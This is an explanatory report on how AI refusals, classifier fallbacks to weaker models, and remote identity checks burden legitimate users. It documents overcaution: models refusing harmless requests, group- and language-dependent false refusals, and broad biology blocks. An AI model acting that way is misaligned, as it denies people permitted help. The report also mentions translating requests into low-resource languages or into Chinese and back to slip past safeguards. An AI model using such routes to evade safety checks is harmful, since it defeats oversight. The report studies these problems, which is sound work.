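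Nobody has established that current commercial models refuse disadvantaged users more often than others. The clearest evidence comes from one superseded model. Later studies of refusal used small and medium-sized open-weight models, and none of them compared real users whose backgrounds were known. The studies do show that a few words about the user can change a model's behaviour, so operators that store such details have reason to test for this effect.

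### Whom the request is about

Refusing a harmful request protects somebody, and the asker loses nothing they were entitled to. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) used only harmful requests in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote 800 templates, such as one for a blog post arguing that a group does not deserve education or healthcare, and filled them in with 41 groups. They sent the resulting requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and distinguished full refusals from answers with a disclaimer.

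Models refused requests that attacked Mexicans, transgender people, Jews or Muslims at some of the highest rates, and requests that attacked Americans, Canadians, the French, men or Taoists at some of the lowest. In one pair of prompts, a model declined to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listed them for the French. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, where the differences were not statistically significant. This unevenness disadvantages members of the groups with low refusal rates, because the model protects them less. The high refusal rates for attacks on transgender people or Muslims are not evidence that these groups get worse service.

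The same caution can harm legitimate users when the task is harmless. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the abuse while keeping the meaning, as a forum moderator might. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the set of posts.

To see which targets set off refusals, Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. A ratio above 1 means the category is over-represented among refusals. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. These ratios do not show that the identity itself caused the refusals, because the refused posts were also more toxic than average and the ratios do not adjust for toxicity. The refusal counts also include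 successful rewrites that came with a moral lecture, which inconvenience a moderator much less than getting no rewrite.

Naming a group is sometimes enough to trigger a refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of a user who wrote that Judaism was their heritage and identity. Llama 3 8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. The mistaken refusal disadvantaged a member of the group that the rule was meant to protect.

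Refusal rates can also vary with the apparent ethnicity of the person in a photograph. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that describe images. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for people who looked Asian and 49.1% for people who looked Middle Eastern. Qwen2-VL's rates ranged from 35.4% for Black people to 50.8% for Asian people. The usual reason given was that judgements should not rest on appearance. That is a sensible answer to some questions about a photograph, so not all of these refusals were mistakes. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

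### The language of the request

The sharpest contrast between languages comes from Zhang, Njuguna and Feng's *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to finish 4,900 neutral sentences, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

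The English refusals also depended on the group. Race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the 169 refusals. Zhang and colleagues give a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this is probably that group's share of all the refusals. They used 50 sentence templates, so the rate for one group should be a multiple of 2%, whereas 30 out of 169 rounds to 17.8%. If the figure is a share, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 sentences about a Black person, or 60%.

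English speakers therefore got more false refusals, but Swahili speakers did not necessarily get better service. GPT-5.2's completions about race and ethnicity contained stereotypes 39.2% of the time in English and 51.2% in Swahili. Refusals probably explain some of that difference, since a refused sentence cannot contain a stereotype. Zhang and colleagues think the model was reacting to particular English words, which would leave Swahili speakers unprotected even when a request was harmful. They cite earlier research in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards nearly 80% of the time. However, native speakers found systematic errors in the machine-translated prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, including a made-up word for "Sikh", so some of the Swahili sentences may not have named the intended group clearly.

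The study of hateful posts found something similar in Chinese, where GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite only 0.44% of posts. Im and colleagues suspect that the model often failed to recognise the abuse. As a workaround, they translated English posts into Chinese, had the model clean them up, and translated them back. This cut the refusal rate on one set of posts from 11.78% to 1.09%. The method helps moderators, but it relies on what appear to be weaker safeguards in Chinese. In other languages the refusal rate went up. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, but the posts differed between languages, so language may not have been the cause.

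Models now rarely refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to several models in nine languages, using translations corrected by medical experts. GPT-5.4 refused 2 of 3,600 times (0.06%), and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall. It never refused in English, but it refused 6 of 400 times in Swahili (1.5%) and 8 of 400 times in Zulu (2.0%).

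Answer quality varied much more. Across ten models, the share of answers scoring below 3 out of 5 rose from 10.3% in English to 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Bad terminology and broken grammar were the main problems, and more than a fifth of the Zulu answers had low safety scores. GPT-5.4 did about equally well in all the languages, so the strongest models may have largely closed this gap. With a weaker model, a Zulu speaker would almost always get an answer, but often a poor one whose errors could go undetected.

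### How much false refusal remains

Researchers measure false refusal with sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The first was XSTest, which contains 250 hand-written prompts. Later sets are larger, and their makers chose prompts that models tend to refuse. In August 2026, Jordan ran several of these sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was one.

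| Test | Prompts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

Models now rarely refuse safe requests on the older tests, but they still often do on the harder ones. These rates also exclude requests that a safety classifier stopped before the model could finish a reply. Opus 5 had the lowest rate on OR-Bench-Hard, at 6.2%, but a classifier blocked another 17.4% of its prompts. A user would therefore have been refused on 23.6% of prompts, with the classifier responsible for nearly three-quarters of those refusals.

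None of these figures estimates how often ordinary users meet a false refusal. The harder sets concentrate on prompts near the boundary, which are presumably a small part of everyday use. Whoever built the test also decided which requests count as "harmless", and an operator may intend to refuse some of them. Those refusals would be unwelcome to the user but would not be errors under the operator's policy.

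Specialists are likely to have harmless requests refused more often. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. One version concerned a harmless human protein, another a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. Each model received every prompt five times, and refusal rates across all three versions ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The model with the highest rate must have refused at least about 84% of the harmless requests, even if it refused all the others.

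Models that refused more often were not reliably safer. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling harmless requests from hazardous ones, and it did not catch more of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, was the best at telling them apart, though six models refused more often overall. A mistaken refusal can also do more harm in this field than in a chat, because laboratories now use language models to run a chain of design programs, and a refusal at any step stops the whole chain.

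Together, these results firmly establish that recent models still refuse many harmless requests in difficult areas, and that the rate depends heavily on the company and the model. They also make it reasonably clear that naming a racial group in an English request can trigger refusals in at least one recent model, GPT-5.2. The evidence on differences between languages is thinner. A low refusal rate in a language is a good sign only if the model's answers in that language are accurate and it still refuses harmful requests.

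### How people react

Users see a range of responses, but a refusal rate counts each one as either a refusal or an answer. Depending on the scoring, a helpful partial answer may be grouped with a curt "I can't answer that" or with a full answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate eight chatbot responses each. Each participant played a role with a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, one asked for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book, and another wanted jokes to use against a particular group. The response was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a partial answer or a full one.

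People liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial answers, which gave general information on the subject without usable details, lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to return less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations and redirections fell in between. The participant's assigned motive made almost no difference overall. Whether the response matched their expectations mattered most. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models decline, cites an earlier study in which people similarly found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than responses that informed or redirected them.

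Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that they seldom gave partial answers on their own, and did so less often than they used other kinds of refusal. One reason may be that reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers lowest.

These findings are a limited guide to the burden of refusals. The participants were acting a part and had no real need for the information, so their frustration had no practical consequences, and the study did not measure whether a refused user would have found the answer elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. Such an answer does not mention that anything is missing, so a legitimate user may assume it is the best the model can do and see no reason to rephrase the question or try another source. Redirections disclosed the refusal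 before offering something related, but people rated them lower. An operator that chose its refusal style by user ratings alone would therefore tend to remove the notice that users need if they are to look for a fallback.

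## Blocked requests that are passed to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic often passes it to a less capable Claude model, which answers instead. The user gets a reply, though possibly a worse one, and sometimes pays for both attempts.

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms. Fable, now at version 5.2, is on general sale and has classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. The Opus models, which are generally less capable, answer most of the requests blocked on Fable.

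### The path of one request

Suppose a security consultant asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, so that a client can test its own server. Classifiers check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also check everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory, so an attached document can trigger a block even if the question is harmless. When a classifier flags the consultant's request, it stops Fable from answering and records a category, in this case "cyber".

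The app then reruns the request on Opus 4.8. The consultant sees a notice that the model has changed, and the reply is labeled with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 unless the consultant switches back to Fable, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. If users have turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Blocked biology requests are rerun on Opus 5 in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

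Anthropic lets the weaker model answer because it can do less damage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable passes to it. The fallback therefore works best for people who did not need Fable. A student with a simple question about viruses loses almost nothing. A security consultant who needs a working exploit may get only general advice. Opus 4.8 also has its own classifiers, which may block the request again.

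Anthropic's test results give a rough idea of the average loss in performance. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Much of that gap probably comes from the safeguards, because the underlying model is the same. On a test of scientific research, the 5.2 versions differed by less than one point. These averages include many tasks that no classifier blocked, so the loss on a blocked task may be much larger.

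The default is different for companies that build Claude into their own products through its API, the interface their software uses to send requests. A blocked request returns a refusal unless the company has set up a fallback, so the product's users depend on the company to do so. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three itself.

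For about an hour after a fallback on the API, Anthropic keeps a record of which model answered and normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. The first reply contains a marker where the second model took over. Later replies have no marker because no model declined those requests, so the developer has to check the model's name or the usage record. A developer who relied only on the marker would tell users about the first switch but not about the later replies from the weaker model.

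### Where the fallback fails

If the fallback model is overloaded, or the company has reached its request limit, Anthropic does not attempt the rerun. It returns the original refusal and names a model to try directly. Anthropic warns developers to allow for the number of refusals they expect, because otherwise fallbacks "degrade to refusals under load". A user can then be refused an answer because the classifiers have just blocked many other people's requests.

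Some blocks have no recommended fallback. Anthropic blocks requests for the model's internal reasoning because competitors can use that text to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. Developers can trigger this block by accident if they ask for a "reasoning" field in the output, and Anthropic advises them to change the prompt. Developers have to arrange retries themselves for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and for requests sent in batches, because Anthropic's servers have no automatic fallback for either.

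A product that runs several agents needs a fallback for each of them. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), only the blocked agent moves to the weaker model, while the others stay on Fable. In automated protein design, a fallback would keep the chain of programs going after a block, but a weaker model would do one of the steps.

Developers may not notice these failures, because the API returns a refusal as a successful response, so ordinary error monitoring misses it. Anthropic advises them to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the gap between the two. The gap is the closest measure here to a completion rate, but it counts any fallback answer as a success, however poor, and does not separate legitimate users from attackers.

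### Who pays for a block

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. It now charges for these requests in three of its five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploits, malware and similar work | None |
| Biology | Dangerous laboratory methods and similar work | Normal input price |
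| Frontier-model development | Help with building competing AI models | Normal input price |
| Reasoning extraction | Requests for the model's internal reasoning | Normal input price |
| General harms | Other areas of the usage policy | None |

If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for the output so far, whatever the category. Anthropic charges separately for the fallback model's answer, at that model's price. In most cases, it credits the customer for the extra cost of loading a stored conversation into a second model. Blocked attempts also count towards the customer's request limit, even when they are free.

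Suppose a biologist sends Fable 5.2 a question with several research papers attached, 50,000 tokens in all, and the answer is 2,000 tokens long. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Opus 5 at $5 and $25. The table assumes that none of the input is already stored and that both models count the same number of tokens.

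| | Paid for Fable 5.2 | Paid for Opus 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | $0.48 | $0 | $0.48 |
| Fable's biology classifier blocks the request and Opus 5 answers | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| The biologist asks Opus 5 directly | $0 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

The blocked biologist pays 46% more than an answer from Fable would have cost, and gets an answer that Opus 5 would have given for $0.30. The security consultant would pay only $0.30 for a blocked request of the same size, because cybersecurity blocks are free and Opus 4.8 costs the same as Opus 5. These sums are small, but agents can send very long requests many times a day, and each biology block on a 500,000-token request costs $4.

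Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, since each failed attempt then costs the attacker money. It chose the three categories because its false positives were lowest there as of September 2026. Anthropic describes low volumes of false positives in its API documentation and low rates on its help page, but gives no figure in either.

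Even if a classifier has a low false positive rate, most of the people charged when a request is blocked may have asked for something harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, but fairness to paying customers depends on the share of blocks that are mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 of a million harmless requests (0.1%) and correctly blocks 500 harmful ones. Two-thirds of the charges would then be for harmless requests.

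Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. Professional virology and drug design are within that scope. When Fable blocks a vaccine researcher's request, Anthropic therefore doesn't count the block as a false positive, or as a false refusal under its policy, even though the researcher is left with a weaker model.

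### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Anthropic originally applied one of Fable 5's safeguards without telling the user. It covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original passage from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model on 9 June. According to that passage, Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective, rather than pass the requests to another model. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

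According to the same passage, this was the only hidden safeguard. Users could see when Fable fell back to a weaker model for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the visible safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

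Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable might speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks but lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. Researchers objected within hours, many of them to the secrecy. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Without a notice, a researcher testing Fable could have published a misleadingly low score.

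Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses. A hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. Anthropic called choosing the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on 11 June.

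The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. By Anthropic's reasoning, visible safeguards are likely to block more legitimate requests than hidden ones, at least at first. But people who know about a block can reword the request or go elsewhere, rather than risk building on an answer they don't know was weakened. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to stop blocking this kind of request altogether.

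### Biologists, clinicians and security defenders

At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that even the question "What is protein?" was passed to the weaker model. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, the company announced that the new version had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

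Patients, students and clinicians gained most from the update. Fable now answers many more everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and gives healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so a virologist may have noticed little difference. Anthropic said in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company later described the 85% as a fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim than a fall in all biology fallbacks.

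Security defenders also got some relief. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a new policy that lets Fable search for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to a weaker model.

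Defenders need some of the same information as attackers. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how a worm that targeted Claude Code stole users' credentials. A classifier blocked the question, and the block message linked to an application form for verified access.

### Verification as a second gate

Anthropic has two programmes that reduce blocks for approved users whose legitimate work keeps triggering its classifiers. Applicants must first spend time proving that they qualify.

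Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security professionals now has three tiers of access, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Organisations that use the API or an Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while customers on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans are eligible for Defense Access. People who reach Claude through another company's product can apply only if that company supports the programme, and Anthropic does not offer them the highest tier, Specialized Access.

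According to Anthropic, an earlier version of the programme was free to join, but members had to let the company retain their data. Anthropic has since made Opus 5 compatible with zero data retention, but this protection can still depend on the product. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* warns users of its programming tool that Cursor turns off zero data retention for requests to the verified models, and that only an organisation's administrators can apply. A freelance tester may therefore be unable to apply through Cursor, and a firm with confidential client code has to weigh the privacy of that code against having fewer requests blocked.

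For API customers, approval takes effect only once someone assigns the new access to particular workspaces, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. Until then, the organisation's staff will continue to face the same blocks.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only certain American organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was working to add more in the US and abroad. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version as available to vetted organisations through the two programmes.

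These rules favour established institutions. A large drug company can assign staff to an application, but a biologist without an institution may not qualify. When Anthropic offered support to university and nonprofit laboratories in August, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models. Security teams can also use Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches. It gained access to Mythos 5 that month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This helps a team that wants to fix its own code more than one that needs to test whether an attack works.

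OpenAI has a similar programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber. It also has a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic compares with Mythos 5.2 in its published test results.

### Were the blocks too broad?

Anthropic argues for broad blocking because the possible harm is large and good uses are hard to tell from bad ones. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, from toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Somebody planning a weapon could describe their work in similar terms.

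The company also has some evidence that the model can substitute for scarce expertise. In an exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists each worked with a specialist in language models to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Six teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the task was beneficial, but the result justifies some caution.

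The possibility of catastrophe dominates the argument because the damage would be so much larger than the harm from a mistaken block. Suppose a mistaken block costs the user $50 in lost time and a successful attack would cause $10 billion in damage. Blocking would be worthwhile if it prevented one attack for every 200 million mistaken blocks. The same calculation would justify blocking far more than biology, so it cannot settle where the boundary should be. It also leaves out the harm from slower medical research and assumes the attacker could not get the same help elsewhere.

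Critics considered those omissions more important. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried. His objection applies most directly to the frontier-model category, where Anthropic restricts its own competitors.

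How much biologists lost from the broad launch depends on the alternative. Anthropic says it would otherwise have held Fable back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Biologists would have had to use Opus during that time anyway, so they lost mainly the time they spent on blocked requests, while people in other fields got Fable sooner. The loss was much larger compared with a release that already had the August classifier, especially for students and clinicians, but Anthropic needed about two months after the launch to produce that classifier.

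The later decision to charge for biology blocks has to be justified by deterrence, not by the early release. But a researcher who triggers one block by accident pays as much for it as an attacker on their thousandth attempt. Anthropic could waive the charge for an account's first few blocks and keep most of the deterrent, although this would also help attackers who used thousands of fake accounts.

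## What happens after a failed identity or age check

Companies and agencies often ask people to prove who they are before restoring an account or paying a benefit. Software now does much of this checking from a photograph of a document and a selfie. Legitimate users can fail the check, and they then need a fallback before anyone will look at their original problem.

### How a remote check works

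The person first photographs an identity document, such as a driving licence, and software checks the picture for signs of forgery. They then take a selfie. A liveness test checks whether the camera is facing a living person, because an impostor might hold up a printed photograph or play a video. Finally, a face-matching program compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.

The program converts each picture into a template, a list of numbers describing the face, and gives the pair a similarity score. It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a scientist at America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the threshold as a policy choice for whoever owns the system. Two error rates depend on it:

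False non-match rate = same-person pairs that score below the threshold ÷ all same-person pairs

False match rate = different-person pairs that reach the threshold ÷ all different-person pairs

A higher threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more legitimate users. Better software reduces both errors. In one of Grother's examples, two programs from 2024 and 2025 matched a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2014 did not. The remaining failures come mostly from very poor pictures, long gaps between photographs, children's faces and injuries. An operator that keeps using old software causes failures that newer software would avoid.

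The false non-match rate covers only the last step of the check. A legitimate user may also fail because the camera cannot read a worn licence or because the liveness test mistakes them for a recording. The share of legitimate users that the whole check rejects (d in the burden formula) can therefore be much higher.

### How many legitimate people fail

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys services for the American government, measured the whole process of remote identity verification. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, report the results for 3,991 people who tried five commercial products in random order, at home and on their own phones. The researchers gave the products animal names and calculated a range around each one's average rejection rate. They called a product inequitable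 if any group's rejection rate fell outside that range.

| Product | Legitimate users rejected | Range that counted as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
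| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None reported |

The best product rejected about one legitimate user in ten, and the worst rejected more than half. The true rates may be higher, because the results leave out people who gave up partway through the study, who may have been less comfortable with the technology. But the researchers did not tell participants whether they had passed, so the rates do not show how many would have succeeded on a second attempt.

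"Equitable" here means only that the study did not detect a difference. The range of failure rates that counts as equitable is wider for small groups, and only 576 participants had skin in the darkest category. Three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit of that range for these participants. Under Badger's range, a group could fail 22% of the time, 1.5 times the average rate, without the study counting it as a disparity.

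NIST sets a tighter limit for face matching. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the agency's current standard for checking identity, requires a program's error rate for any group to be no more than 25% worse than its overall rate. Groups are defined by traits such as sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. If the same rule applied to the whole check, Marmot's worst group could fail at most 13.1% of the time, compared with 15% under the GSA study's limit.

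The standard caps the false non-match rate at 1% but lets document-scanning software reject up to 10% of genuine documents. If the two kinds of error were independent, a service that just met both limits would turn away 10.9% of legitimate users, before counting any who failed the liveness test. An auditor who tested only the face match could therefore miss most of the failures. The 10.9% figure is close to Marmot's actual result, but this does not prove that documents caused most of Marmot's rejections. GSA left for later analysis which step rejected the most people and whether owners of newer or more expensive phones did better.

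### Why the face match fails some groups more often

NIST found in 2019 that most face-recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. False matches and false non-matches have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false non-matches depend heavily on picture quality. Poor lighting can leave a dark-skinned face underexposed or a fair-skinned face overexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. The camera or the room partly causes these failures, so better equipment and instructions can reduce them.

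False match rates vary between groups even when the pictures are good, often because the training data included too few people from some groups. A false match harms the person whose identity an impostor is using. Members of a group can therefore pass the check easily and still be poorly protected by it, much as language models refuse fewer attacks on some groups than on others. The GSA study counted only false rejections, so it does not show which groups were more at risk from false matches.

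### The routes after a failure

Services usually start with the route that is cheapest for the operator, which is to ask the applicant to try again. Later routes take more staff time and require more of the applicant.

| Route | What it demands | Who may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Good light, a working camera and patience | People with an old phone, poor sight or a face that has changed since the photograph |
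| Another document | A second photo ID that is valid and undamaged | People who own only one, or none |
| Code by post | A recorded address where letters arrive | People who are homeless or have just moved |
| Video call | A camera, a steady connection and somewhere private | People without broadband or who cannot follow spoken instructions |
| Visit in person | Transport and free time during opening hours | Disabled people, carers and people in remote areas |
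| Someone who vouches | A willing person who can pass an identity check | People who are isolated, or whose friends also lack documents |

A retry helps most when the failure happened by chance, such as from a blurred photograph. If a service sent everyone Marmot rejected to Badger, and the two products' errors were independent, only 1.5% of legitimate users would fail both. In practice, the same damaged licence or cheap phone is likely to cause both checks to fail, so the real figure would be higher, and the people still rejected would be those whom retrying helps least.

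Anthropic's identity check for some Claude users relies mainly on the first two routes. Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude* tells people who fail the check to retake the picture in better light, try another government photo ID, or fill in a form if they run out of attempts. Anthropic does not accept mobile driving licences or temporary paper IDs. Someone waiting for a replacement licence may have only a temporary paper one, and without a passport they would have to rely on the form. The page gives the usual verification time as under five minutes but gives no response time for the form.

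NIST's standard (Temoshok et al.) also allows services at the lower two of its three assurance levels to verify someone with a code sent to a confirmed postal address or phone number. A posted code lasts up to 21 days in the contiguous United States and 30 days elsewhere, and a code sent by phone lasts ten minutes. A service may also issue a "continuation code" so that a person who fails online can finish in person without starting again.

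In the standard, staff who handle difficult cases are called "trusted referees". They can look at additional evidence, such as when a recent marriage explains why two records show different names. The standard lists disabled and older people, victims of identity theft, people displaced by disasters, and those without a bank account among those likely to need a referee. Referees must learn to compare faces and spot forged documents, and the service has to test them every year.

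A referee is not necessarily better than software at matching faces. Grother says that automated systems are far superior to people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person comparing them is tired, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. A video call is more useful for other problems, because a referee can ask the caller to move a lamp or hold up a different document. Telephone and video queues also add waiting time.

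People may outperform software at recognizing faces they know well, which is an argument for letting them vouch for applicants. Temoshok and colleagues call the person who vouches an "applicant reference", who can confirm an applicant's identity or explain a circumstance such as homelessness. The reference must pass an identity check at the same level as the applicant or higher, and the service may ask for proof of the relationship, such as a power of attorney. Vouching shifts part of the burden to a friend or caseworker, who gives up time and personal data and may take on legal liability.

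NIST's identity standard requires some of these protections ("shall") and only recommends others ("should"). A service must offer a way to complain about failures and delays, make it easy to find and use, assess whether it resolves problems, and document how it handles exceptions. Providing referees and accepting people who vouch for an applicant are only recommended, except that a service must accept people who vouch for applicants under 18. A service could therefore comply with a complaints form and no referee. American federal agencies have had to follow NIST's identity standards since 2019, but private companies can choose whether to.

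The standard requires a record of every session with a referee, including why the case reached one, what evidence the person showed and what the referee decided. A service could use these records to calculate a completion rate for people who reached a referee, but the rate would leave out those who gave up before that.

### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

The strongest causal evidence on how strict checks affect legitimate users comes from Jharkhand, a state in eastern India where poor households buy subsidised food from licensed ration shops. The state began requiring a household member to authenticate at the shop, normally with a fingerprint that a device compared with the record held under Aadhaar, India's national identity number. It aimed to reduce leakage, meaning food that the government pays for but entitled households never receive.

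In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) combined a large randomised experiment with natural experiments. The randomised experiment compared areas randomly chosen to introduce authentication first with areas still waiting. The study's 2020 working paper found that authentication by itself did not reduce leakage and slightly increased the typical household's cost of collecting rations. Households that had not previously registered an ID received 10% less in benefits.

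A fingerprint check may not stop leakage, partly because it proves only who came to the shop. It can prevent a stranger from collecting a household's rice, but a shopkeeper can still record the full ration and hand over less.

Leakage fell substantially in a later stage, when the state began using the authenticated sales records to decide how much food to send each shop. A shop whose records implied leftover stock received less. If the shopkeeper had already sold that stock illegally, there was less for customers, and the benefits households received fell too. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

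Critics of the study, led by the economist Jean Drèze, dispute how the researchers presented it. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, they object that press summaries implied the study had experimental evidence that leakage had fallen, when it had none. The working paper's results support this objection. The fall in leakage came with a reform that the researchers had not randomised, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that authentication alone took benefits from unregistered households.

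The burden fell on households that had not enrolled or linked an ID before the reform began. This did not make them more likely to be cheating, but they had to do it before they could use their ration cards normally. Someone who fails a selfie check because they lack a second document is in a similar position. The comparison is loose in other ways, since an online identity check often happens once, while a ration customer has to authenticate repeatedly and can fail on any visit.

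### Social Security's online accounts

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, now depends heavily on remote identity checks. Kimery (2026), in *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale*, reported in September that the agency had reached 105 million online accounts. The government's Login.gov and the private company ID.me verify users' identities.

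That total leaves out anybody who failed both services and gave up. The completion rate and the number of office visits after a failed check would better show how well the fallback works.

Going to an office instead is hard for many of the agency's customers, who are often old or disabled. In March 2025, the agency announced that people who could not prove their identity online would have to come in person to claim benefits or change their bank details. The following month it dropped the requirement for benefit claims, so people could still claim by phone, the route that those without a computer or a car relied on most.

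### Adults judged too young

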